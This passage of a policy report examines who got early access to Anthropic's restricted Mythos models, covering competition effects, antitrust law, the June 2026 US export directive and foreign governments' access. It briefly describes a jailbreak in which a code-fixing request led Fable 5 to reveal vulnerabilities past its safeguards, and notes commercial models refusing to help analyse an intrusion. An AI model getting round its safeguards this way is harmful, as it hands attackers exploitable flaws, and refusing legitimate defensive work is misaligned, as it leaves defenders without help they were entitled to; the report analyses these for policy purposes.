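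It is also unclear whether buyers would notice any improvement in the partners' products. A customer who counts published flaws might conclude that the products had become worse. Fewer attacks would be more persuasive, but Mosk found no fall in their number. The partners together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Any fall would probably come later, because attackers developed many of the exploits they used in 2026 before the launch.

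### Security products and the partner label

Security vendors have the most to gain from early access because they sell protection. CrowdStrike had a record quarter after Glasswing began. In the three months to the end of July, it added $333 million in annual recurring revenue, 51% more than a year earlier (Vellante, 2026). Its chief executive, George Kurtz, credited "the Mythos moment" with persuading the mass market that AI needs security (CrowdStrike, 2026).

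Vellante thinks that Mythos frightened companies into buying security immediately, and that CrowdStrike benefited because its software already ran on so many machines. Neither explanation requires CrowdStrike's products to have improved. Frightened buyers could also go to vendors outside the program. Okta, which sells login security and wasn't a launch partner, beat forecasts at about the same time. Crediting early access with any of CrowdStrike's growth would require comparing the partners with similar vendors that were left out. No such comparison of sales or share prices appears to exist.

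There are few products to judge by. *Frontier AI gap drives CrowdStrike SafeMind security models* (Villamil, 2026) reports that in September CrowdStrike and Nvidia, both launch partners, presented SafeMind, a security model with attacking and defending agents. The two companies may have used what they learned from Mythos, but there is no public evidence either way.

The clearest example of a tool running on the restricted model is Athena, made by Chainguard, a start-up that was not a launch partner. Athena confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour Mythos run, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most of the flaws would let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in. So a restricted model can improve a security product, but the firm that benefits need not be an incumbent.

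Some members also use the program's name in their marketing. Tanium, which makes software for managing an organisation's computers, says on its *Glasswing* page that it is testing Mythos on its own code, and invites visitors to book a demonstration of its product Tanium Atlas. This testing may well make Tanium's software safer, but it provides little evidence of how well Atlas protects a customer. A hurried buyer might still mistake membership for an endorsement by Anthropic. No published sales figures show that this happens, and no insurer appears to have offered better terms to partners or their customers.

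Excluded vendors and start-ups don't seem to have complained publicly of losing business. They may have lost little, or they may have kept quiet because complaining would show customers that they lacked the best tool, or because they hoped to join the program later.

### How much business can change hands in six months?

Companies usually buy security software by subscription and reconsider it when the contract ends. A head start therefore mainly helps a vendor win customers whose contracts with rivals expire while it lasts.

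Suppose a partner gets a new tool six months before a rival does, and the rival has 1,200 customers whose renewal dates are spread evenly over time. If the customers have one-year contracts, half of them (600) come up for renewal before the rival gets the tool. If they have three-year contracts, a sixth (200) do. The share that comes up for renewal is the length of the head start divided by the length of the contract.

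If the tool persuades one in ten of these customers to leave, the rival loses 60 customers on one-year contracts or 20 on three-year contracts. A customer who signs with the partner for three years stays away three times as long as one who signs for a year, so if everyone returns at the next renewal, the rival loses 60 customer-years of business in both cases. If they never return, because replacing security software on thousands of machines is slow and risky, the rival with one-year contracts permanently loses three times as many customers.

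A start-up may have no customers to lose, but by the time it gets the tool, some of the buyers it hoped to win have just signed with the partner. If those contracts last three years, the start-up has to wait much longer for another chance.

Six months is a realistic figure. DefectDojo, a security vendor outside the launch group, got Mythos in October, about six months after Glasswing began. Anderson's *You're Being Misled About Mythos* describes the company's experience after a week of use. Excluded vendors still had other AI models in the meantime. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn flaws into working exploits, Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A vendor using GPT-5.5 had a weaker tool than Mythos, but fewer of its customers had a reason to leave than if it had no AI at all.

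### Influence on the model and dependence on its maker

Early users can also influence how a model develops. They discover which legitimate requests it refuses and which of its findings are false alarms, and a developer will try to fix what its users complain about. Anthropic described several weeks of close collaboration with its partners before it expanded the program in June, though it also worked with open-source maintainers, the wider security industry and the US government.

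Much of this influence probably helps everyone, since a hospital wants fewer false alarms just as much as a bank does. The influence would harm competition if, for example, it made the model work best with one vendor's products, though there is no public example of this.

Partners and their customers can become dependent on the model too. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, so three of the launch partners also earned money from distributing it. Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that ties between technology platforms and AI developers are mostly an efficient division of labour, in which the platforms supply money and computing power. That reasonably explains selling through three clouds, but it doesn't justify giving some cloud customers the model before others.

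A company that builds its security work around one model may find it hard to switch to another. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers substantial switching costs from users' willingness to pay several times the price of open models. But some of those users may pay more because the model is better.

Anthropic's prices have fallen, which suggests that it is not yet exploiting locked-in customers. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much. Anthropic could still raise prices later, once customers have spent their free credits and rebuilt their systems around the model.

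Dependence is riskier for a small vendor than for CrowdStrike or Nvidia, which can afford to build a model together. Anthropic also sells code scanning with Mythos, and a vendor without access to the model couldn't build a competing service on it. Anthropic has a plausible security argument for letting customers use the scanner but not the model, though the arrangement also favours its own product.

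Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, has an economic model of this conflict. An AI supplier that competes with its own customers can gain by giving them worse service, but it then loses fees from those who leave. Restricting the best model is another way to weaken them. Besanson measures the incentive with two numbers:

- The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best public one, divided by the capability of the restricted model.
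- Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model.

The supplier's gain from shutting out rivals rises with both τ and κ. For Mythos in April, Besanson put τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95, giving a product of 0.24 to 0.38. The paper suggests that a product above 0.2, without adequate transparency, should count in favour of regulating a supplier. The later ExploitBench scores support the estimate of τ. Mythos scored 57.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scored 38.1, so τ was (57.2 − 38.1) / 57.2, or 0.33. If half of Anthropic's paying customers had access to Mythos, κ would be 0.5 and the product about 0.17, which is below the threshold.

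These numbers describe an incentive, and Besanson calls them illustrative. They don't show that Anthropic restricted Mythos in order to weaken competitors.

### Could selective access break competition law?

American companies can normally choose their customers, even if they have a monopoly. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the smaller company its lift tickets, even at full price. The court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up profitable sales and had shown no convincing reason for doing so other than to hurt its rival.

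The court kept this exception narrow in *Trinko* (2004). A customer of a rival telephone company accused Verizon of giving rivals poor access to its network. The court rejected the claim, partly because forcing companies to share what they have built can discourage investment. It put *Aspen Skiing* at or near the limit of what the law forbids. Verizon had never dealt voluntarily with these rivals, and it didn't sell the public the service they wanted.

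A security vendor that Anthropic turned away would probably lose under these cases. The vendor would have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, and Anthropic could reply that it had never supplied the vendor with Mythos and had good security reasons not to. The vendor's best argument would be that Anthropic sells Mythos to others at a published price, much as the Aspen company sold lift tickets to everyone but its rival.

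The vendor would also have to explain why Anthropic wanted to hurt it. CrowdStrike might gain from a weaker competitor, but Anthropic gains only if the vendor competes with Anthropic's own security products. A vendor would have a stronger case if it had built a product on Mythos and lost access after it started taking customers from Anthropic's scanner.

European law gives excluded firms somewhat more protection. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, for example by treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. A refusal to supply a competitor is harder to challenge. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, the competitor has to show that it can't do without the product, that the refusal would probably eliminate it as a competitor, and that no objective reason justifies the refusal.

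In 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this test in a case about Google's Android Auto. It ruled that a dominant company that opens a platform to other firms may be abusing its position if it shuts one out, even if that firm could survive without the platform. But the court accepted that a threat to the platform's security could justify shutting a firm out, and Anthropic would surely rely on that.

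A complainant would first have to show that Anthropic is dominant. Besanson puts its share of business use of language models through APIs at 32%, well below the 50% at which European courts usually presume dominance. A regulator could define a narrower market, such as models that can find and exploit flaws with little human help. Anthropic's lead in that market was much clearer in April than in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber.

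### Agreements between competitors

The law is stricter when competitors act together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include competitors jointly refusing to deal with another firm (a group boycott). Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, warned that Glasswing could break this law because its members had exclusive use of Mythos and shared technical information. Singh noted that CrowdStrike was a member while smaller security firms were not, and that it was unclear why Meta and Oracle were missing.

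The boycott argument depends on who chose the members. Anthropic appears to have chosen them itself, and there is no public evidence that the partners helped decide whom to leave out. A supplier that chooses its own customers is not normally taking part in a boycott.

Information sharing is a more realistic worry, because engineers from competing cloud firms could move from discussing flaws to discussing unreleased products. Still, the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

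Singh proposed that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a plan in advance. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. It could examine whether partners were using Mythos only to secure their systems and not to improve their products. That distinction hardly exists for CrowdStrike, which sells security products.

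The legal risk would be much greater if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on whom to admit. At present, a vendor that one company refuses can try the other. A joint list would remove that option and give two competitors control over who gets the best security tools. Some cooperation would still be useful, since OpenAI would want to know if Anthropic caught a user selling exploits. The companies could share evidence of misuse but decide separately whom to admit, which would reduce the legal risk but not eliminate it.

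In the lawsuit closest to this issue so far, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. These included a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged industry-wide cooperation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal AI Slowdown Agreement*, 2026).

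AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration might be just as suspicious of a joint policy on which defenders get early access.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public complaint or official inquiry in the United States about selective access itself. It is less clear whether there are any in Europe, partly because authorities there can make preliminary inquiries without announcing them.

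Regulators could also ask for better rules without proving that anyone broke the law. Besanson would accept restricted access as a genuine safety measure if the developer publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and explains what has to happen before a wider release. Besanson concludes that Glasswing met these conditions in April, and notes that its members included Google and Microsoft even though they compete with Anthropic.

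That is good evidence that Anthropic did not simply exclude its own competitors. But many small security vendors had a need as legitimate as CrowdStrike's, so the program probably failed the condition about comparable need. It came much closer to meeting that condition in October, when Anthropic let organisations apply.

### When do excluded firms benefit too?

The best defence of early access is that fixes to widely used software protect everyone who runs it. A small cloud host that competes with Amazon still benefits when someone fixes a flaw in Linux. Mosk found that Linux distributions, whose security teams had no access to Mythos, shipped fixes for the flaws the partners found as quickly as before, with a median delay of one day.

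The benefit can even reach direct competitors. Singh worried that Google could secure its browser while rivals could not, but Mozilla also used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox. Several smaller browsers use the same open-source code as Google's Chrome, so they can adopt its repairs.

This defence fails where competitors write their own code. A repair to CrowdStrike's software does not protect a smaller vendor's customers. Even users of the repaired product have to install the patch, which takes many companies weeks or months, according to Alspach's *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (2026).

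Independent researchers may partly make up for this. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Part of that decline may reflect an earlier trend. Other researchers more than offset it, and outside reports of flaws in the partners' code roughly tripled, so excluded firms gained attention without the partners losing any.

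Programs also take in new members, such as DefectDojo. But this ends the incumbents' advantage only if newcomers get the latest model. Suppose a developer releases a better model every six months and gives it to large partners three months before anyone else. An excluded vendor would then be behind half the time, even though each head start lasted only three months. OpenAI's rule that only organisations already in its Red tier can apply for GPT-6 Cyber could have this effect if entry to Red is slow.

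Other developers can shorten the period of exclusive access by releasing comparable models, but open models were still far behind in June. GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half Mythos Preview's score. Even a good open model doesn't suit every buyer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out that downloadable models are a poor fit for customers who need a supplier they can hold accountable. Security vendors often have such customers.

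An open model that matched Mythos would give small vendors the same capability CrowdStrike has, but it would also reach attackers. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), which examines Africa's exclusion from Glasswing, argues that attackers would benefit first because they need nobody's approval. They could use the model against a small vendor's products before the vendor had finished repairing them.

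## Does early access favour some governments over others?

A security vendor that Anthropic turns away can still apply to OpenAI. A foreign government gains less from having a second supplier, because both are American companies and in June 2026 the US government restricted who could use both companies' newest models. American organisations were the first to get Mythos and, after the US government interrupted access, the first to get it back.

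### Who got Mythos, and when

Some parts of the American government also had to wait for access. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that the NSA, which hacks foreign systems and protects American ones, was using Mythos Preview. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, was reportedly testing it. CISA, which helps banks and power stations defend themselves, had received only a briefing.

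Nobody has publicly explained why the NSA, which also carries out attacks, had Mythos well before CISA, whose whole job is defence. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the administration was shifting influence over cyber policy to the White House's national cyber director. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA got access around 10 June and that the White House had still not told it how to use the model. The only NSA use that officials have described, however, was defensive. GovCon Wire reported that it was an authorised test of the government's own networks.

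Britain was the first foreign government to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release, reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some British financial institutions also had access before June, according to The Next Web.

Japan's three largest banks came next. AESOP Academy (2026) reports that the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 22 May that they would have Mythos within two weeks. The banks had learned this in meetings with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Cabinet members do not usually deliver news about a private company's product, so Bessent's involvement suggests that Washington already had some say in who got it.

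Anthropic didn't name the countries in its June expansion. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026), citing the Financial Times, listed 14. Eight are in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand. All but Switzerland and India are American allies, and all but India are rich. None is in Africa or Latin America. The list is incomplete, however, because Anthropic said there were more than 15 countries.

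| Recipient | First known access | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | April | Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June |
| UK AI Security Institute | April | Did not get Mythos 5.1 before its September release |
| Japan's three largest banks | Promised for early June | Not publicly known |
| South Korea's cyber agency, KISA | June | Not publicly known |
| SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier | June | Removed within days |
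| CISA | About 10 June | Had only the older Preview model in June |
| ENISA, the EU's cyber agency | September | Got Mythos 5 but not the newer 5.1 |

### How the June directive came about

The first dispute was over SK Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that shortly after the expansion of 2 June, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the carrier because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied at once. SK Telecom's own Chinese business had about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024 and has seven employees. American officials were apparently worried about its parent, SK Group, which has large interests in China. But the chip maker SK hynix belongs to the same group and got access to Mythos in the same expansion, so the objection should have applied to it as well. SK Telecom denies any ties to China.

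The government was already checking Anthropic's list at this point, without a legal order. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, says officials had approved 111 organisations when Anthropic told them it had admitted about 50 more. Anthropic then took several days to supply the new names, including SK Telecom. Whatever the truth about SK Telecom, the delay gave officials a reason to doubt Anthropic's control over its own program.

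On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. When they asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, it identified vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from revealing. The White House learned of Amazon's concerns.

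At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national anywhere use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

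Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that he had given no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone.

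### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

The public evidence suggests that early access probably does not favour some governments over others, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5: the company's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

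Outside experts mostly opposed the restrictions, and more than 80 security executives and specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift them. Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

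The government never published its reasons for the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he credited such assessments to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Either CAISI's view changed during June, or someone else's concerns mattered more.

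### From a ban to an approved list

The directive named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early partners kept the Preview, including Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos. CISA could also keep using its new access, while parts of the NSA lost the later model. If the danger was a foreign spy reaching Mythos through a careless partner, the Preview posed much the same danger, and about 200 organisations had been given it. The government may have thought the newer model was much more capable, but it didn't say so publicly.

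On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for organisations on a list attached to a second letter, and for their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations on the list at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

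OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day to roughly 20 customers it didn't name. An Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne said the administration had approved them. OpenAI described the government's role more softly, saying it had told the government who the participants were and was limiting the release at the government's request. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

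The directive ended on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counted 18 days since Anthropic had pulled it. At first, only the approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for other partners at home and abroad, so ending the licence requirement didn't restore the access foreign partners had on 11 June.

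### How running a model for a foreigner became an export

Export controls were written for things that cross a border, such as machines and blueprints. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national. But when a user in Seoul sends Mythos a request, the model runs on a server that Anthropic controls, and the user receives only the answer.

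Commerce had previously treated this kind of use as outside its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests Commerce did not already have it. One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited is meant for sales that might reach military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying it to all foreigners.

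Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Because Commerce withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful, and the department can still claim the power. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. He also said the letter didn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

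### What an approved list means for a foreign defender

From 26 June, a Canadian engineer working for an American bank on Lutnick's list could use Mythos 5, because the exemption covered the foreign employees of listed organisations. A Canadian engineer working for a Canadian bank could not, even if her bank had better security and had passed all of Anthropic's checks. She had no say in the policy, and her government could only ask Washington to change it.

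Even a listed organisation could not plan on having the tool with much confidence, since Lutnick could remove it from the list. A foreign organisation's access depended on two decisions, Anthropic's and the American government's, and either could change for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. For example, SK Telecom's removal and the Amazon jailbreak helped bring about an order that would have cut off a hospital in Lyon that had nothing to do with either.

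This dependence frustrated European officials and other allies, according to Semafor. Ground News' *The Trump Administration Plans to Deny G7 Countries Access* carried a report that even G7 governments would not get Mythos 5 and that Britain had asked for an exception. The Japanese government began talking more to OpenAI and Google, according to The Asia Business Daily. Those talks protected Japan against a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but not against a general American policy, as OpenAI's limited release showed soon afterwards.

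South Korea mostly responded by strengthening its ties with Anthropic. Five days after the directive, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed an agreement with the science ministry that named SK Telecom among the local partners. African countries had little Mythos access to lose. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* had already described their exclusion from Glasswing. In June, their users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

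### Why ENISA waited five months

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the best-documented case of a friendly government body that wanted access to Mythos and couldn't get it. Anthropic and the European Commission held four or five meetings in the spring. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to be given access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, saying it had come at short notice. OpenAI offered the EU access to one of its models during this period, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

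Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after Commission officials visited San Francisco on 29 May. By then, part of the delay was on the European side, because the EU still had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also had to agree on how far Anthropic could see into EU systems while European officials used Mythos, heise online reported in *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This is difficult because the monitoring that lets a developer catch misuse would also let an American company watch a European agency look for weaknesses in its own defences.

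ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, and a Commission spokesman confirmed on the 10th that the agency was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 100 days after news of the offer broke on 2 June. The directive was in force for only 18 of those days, though the need to coordinate foreign access with Washington lasted longer. If open models trail by about eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimated, ENISA missed nearly two-fifths of the head start that Mythos 5 offered.

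OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, because it presumably already had working arrangements with ENISA. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) notes that the agency had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber. Still, OpenAI's speed shows that neither American law nor ENISA's own limits made a long wait inevitable by September.

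The EU's new powers may have helped secure the agreement. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and it had said it would use its powers to get Mythos if necessary. It hasn't said whether that pressure led to the agreement. ENISA's admission also doesn't show when European companies gained access, since organisations in at least eight EU and neighbouring countries were already on the June list.

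Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although similar American bodies did get early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason. In June it had promised the US government expanded early access, which may have made American testing the priority, but nothing public shows that the promise required leaving Britain out.

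### Should a government control who abroad gets access?

A government can know things about an applicant that a company can't. Anthropic can check that a carrier is a registered business with good login security, but it can't tell whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone there. Each new country also adds more contractors, and its laws may require members to report flaws to their own government, as Microsoft found with its Chinese partners. That government may then use what it learns against people it was never supposed to target, as buyers of spyware did.

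Jailbreaks strengthen the argument for acting fast, because a jailbreak is a piece of text that anyone who learns it can use from their own account. Closing one account doesn't stop it, as it would with a stolen login. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed badly, attackers everywhere could have had something close to Mythos within hours, and it would have been sensible to suspend the model while Anthropic fixed it.

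However, that is a reason to suspend access for everybody. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a rule about nationality would have left Americans free to use it. Nationality is also a poor guide to trustworthiness. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker, came from one of America's closest allies. The rule also kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from the models while the company was trying to fix them.

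Excluding foreigners leaves Americans exposed too. Suppose a German firm makes controllers for water plants and sells half of them in the United States. If the firm can't use Mythos, the flaws in its code remain in American plants as well as German ones, and American partners can't look for them because they don't have the code. Open-source software is different because anyone with access to Mythos can scan it and everyone can install the fix. Exclusion therefore does the most harm where a country depends on software that only its own firms or agencies can inspect, such as a tax system or a national health record.

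Excluded defenders will also use other models. When Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July, the commercial models it tried refused to analyse the attacker's commands. Its staff instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) uses the case to argue for better access for defenders, which Ondrejka's company would profit from. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because of the refusals, not because of its nationality, but a foreign agency without a licence would face the same choice. GLM-5.2 is much weaker than Mythos at writing exploits, but it was evidently good enough at reading logs.

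On balance, a government check on individual applicants is justified, particularly for the tiers that allow exploit writing. The case for barring all foreigners by default is weak, because the US government had already got SK Telecom removed by asking.

### The rules in December 2026

The June licence requirement is no longer in force, and the remaining US arrangements are mostly voluntary. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler's warning to Congress makes it risky for developers not to take part. The government also helps to vet applicants to Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, so an electricity company outside the United States needs the US government's approval as well as Anthropic's to join.

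Another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Those two commitments concern how the companies run themselves and give foreign defenders no right to access.

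China proposed its own controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick treated that kind of access as an export. Technology that is already public is exempt, so a country refused Mythos could keep using models like GLM-5.2, but it might not get their successors if Chinese developers stopped publishing them. The list isn't final, but exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

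### Alliance, business, law or readiness?

Alliance with the United States explains the broad order best. Britain came first among foreign governments, and nearly all the countries named in June were allies. But Anthropic says it chose organisations whose failure could affect huge numbers of people, and such organisations are concentrated in rich countries, most of which are also American allies. India's inclusion fits that explanation better than it fits alliance. A list of 14 countries with few named members isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

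Law was the most important factor for a few weeks. In June it outweighed every other consideration, including alliances, and determined that Americans would return first. It doesn't explain CISA's wait, which happened inside one government, or Britain's exclusion from testing in September, two months after the directive ended. Technical readiness explains some of ENISA's delay and perhaps some of CISA's.

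The evidence that commercial ties influence access is weaker. The Korea Times' *Korea joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing for Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK hynix, both expected to join in June, had invested in Anthropic. They also make memory chips and devices used worldwide, so they would have been strong candidates anyway. KISA, a South Korean public agency, was admitted without having invested. Stronger evidence would be a foreign investor in Anthropic that was admitted while more important rivals were excluded, but no such case is publicly known.

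## Are defender programs marketing or regulatory positioning?

A developer can benefit from a defender program without favouring any of its members. Calling a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, which can bring in customers and investors and give the company more say in how governments regulate AI. Critics of Project Glasswing often make this charge as a whole, but it contains four claims, and some could be true while others are false:

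- Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do.
- It limited access because it lacked computing power, or for some other commercial reason, and called this safety.
- It used scarcity and alarm to sell its products.
- It meant the program to steer regulation.

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Bruce Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. But he also wrote that people panicking about AI hacking were right about the problem.

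### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI set the pattern in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers had built and released their own copy. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI at the time, as Fortune (2026) pointed out when Anthropic announced Mythos.

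Sceptics think AI companies have repeated the trick ever since. *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, a post in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, summarised it as "Scare, hype, release". Events fit that summary, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, in June. But a company that sincerely wanted to delay a dangerous model would also release it eventually, so the sequence doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere.

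The delayed release of GPT-2 shows that a developer can overestimate a danger. It is weaker evidence about whether a delay is useful, because nobody could make the public immune to fake text in nine months. When the danger comes from flaws in software, its makers can repair some of them in that time, and outsiders can count the repairs.

### How good was Mythos at attacking?

The best independent test came from Britain's AI Security Institute. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an intruder can take over in 32 steps. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April, Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged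 16 steps. Mythos also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one, where no defenders were watching and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

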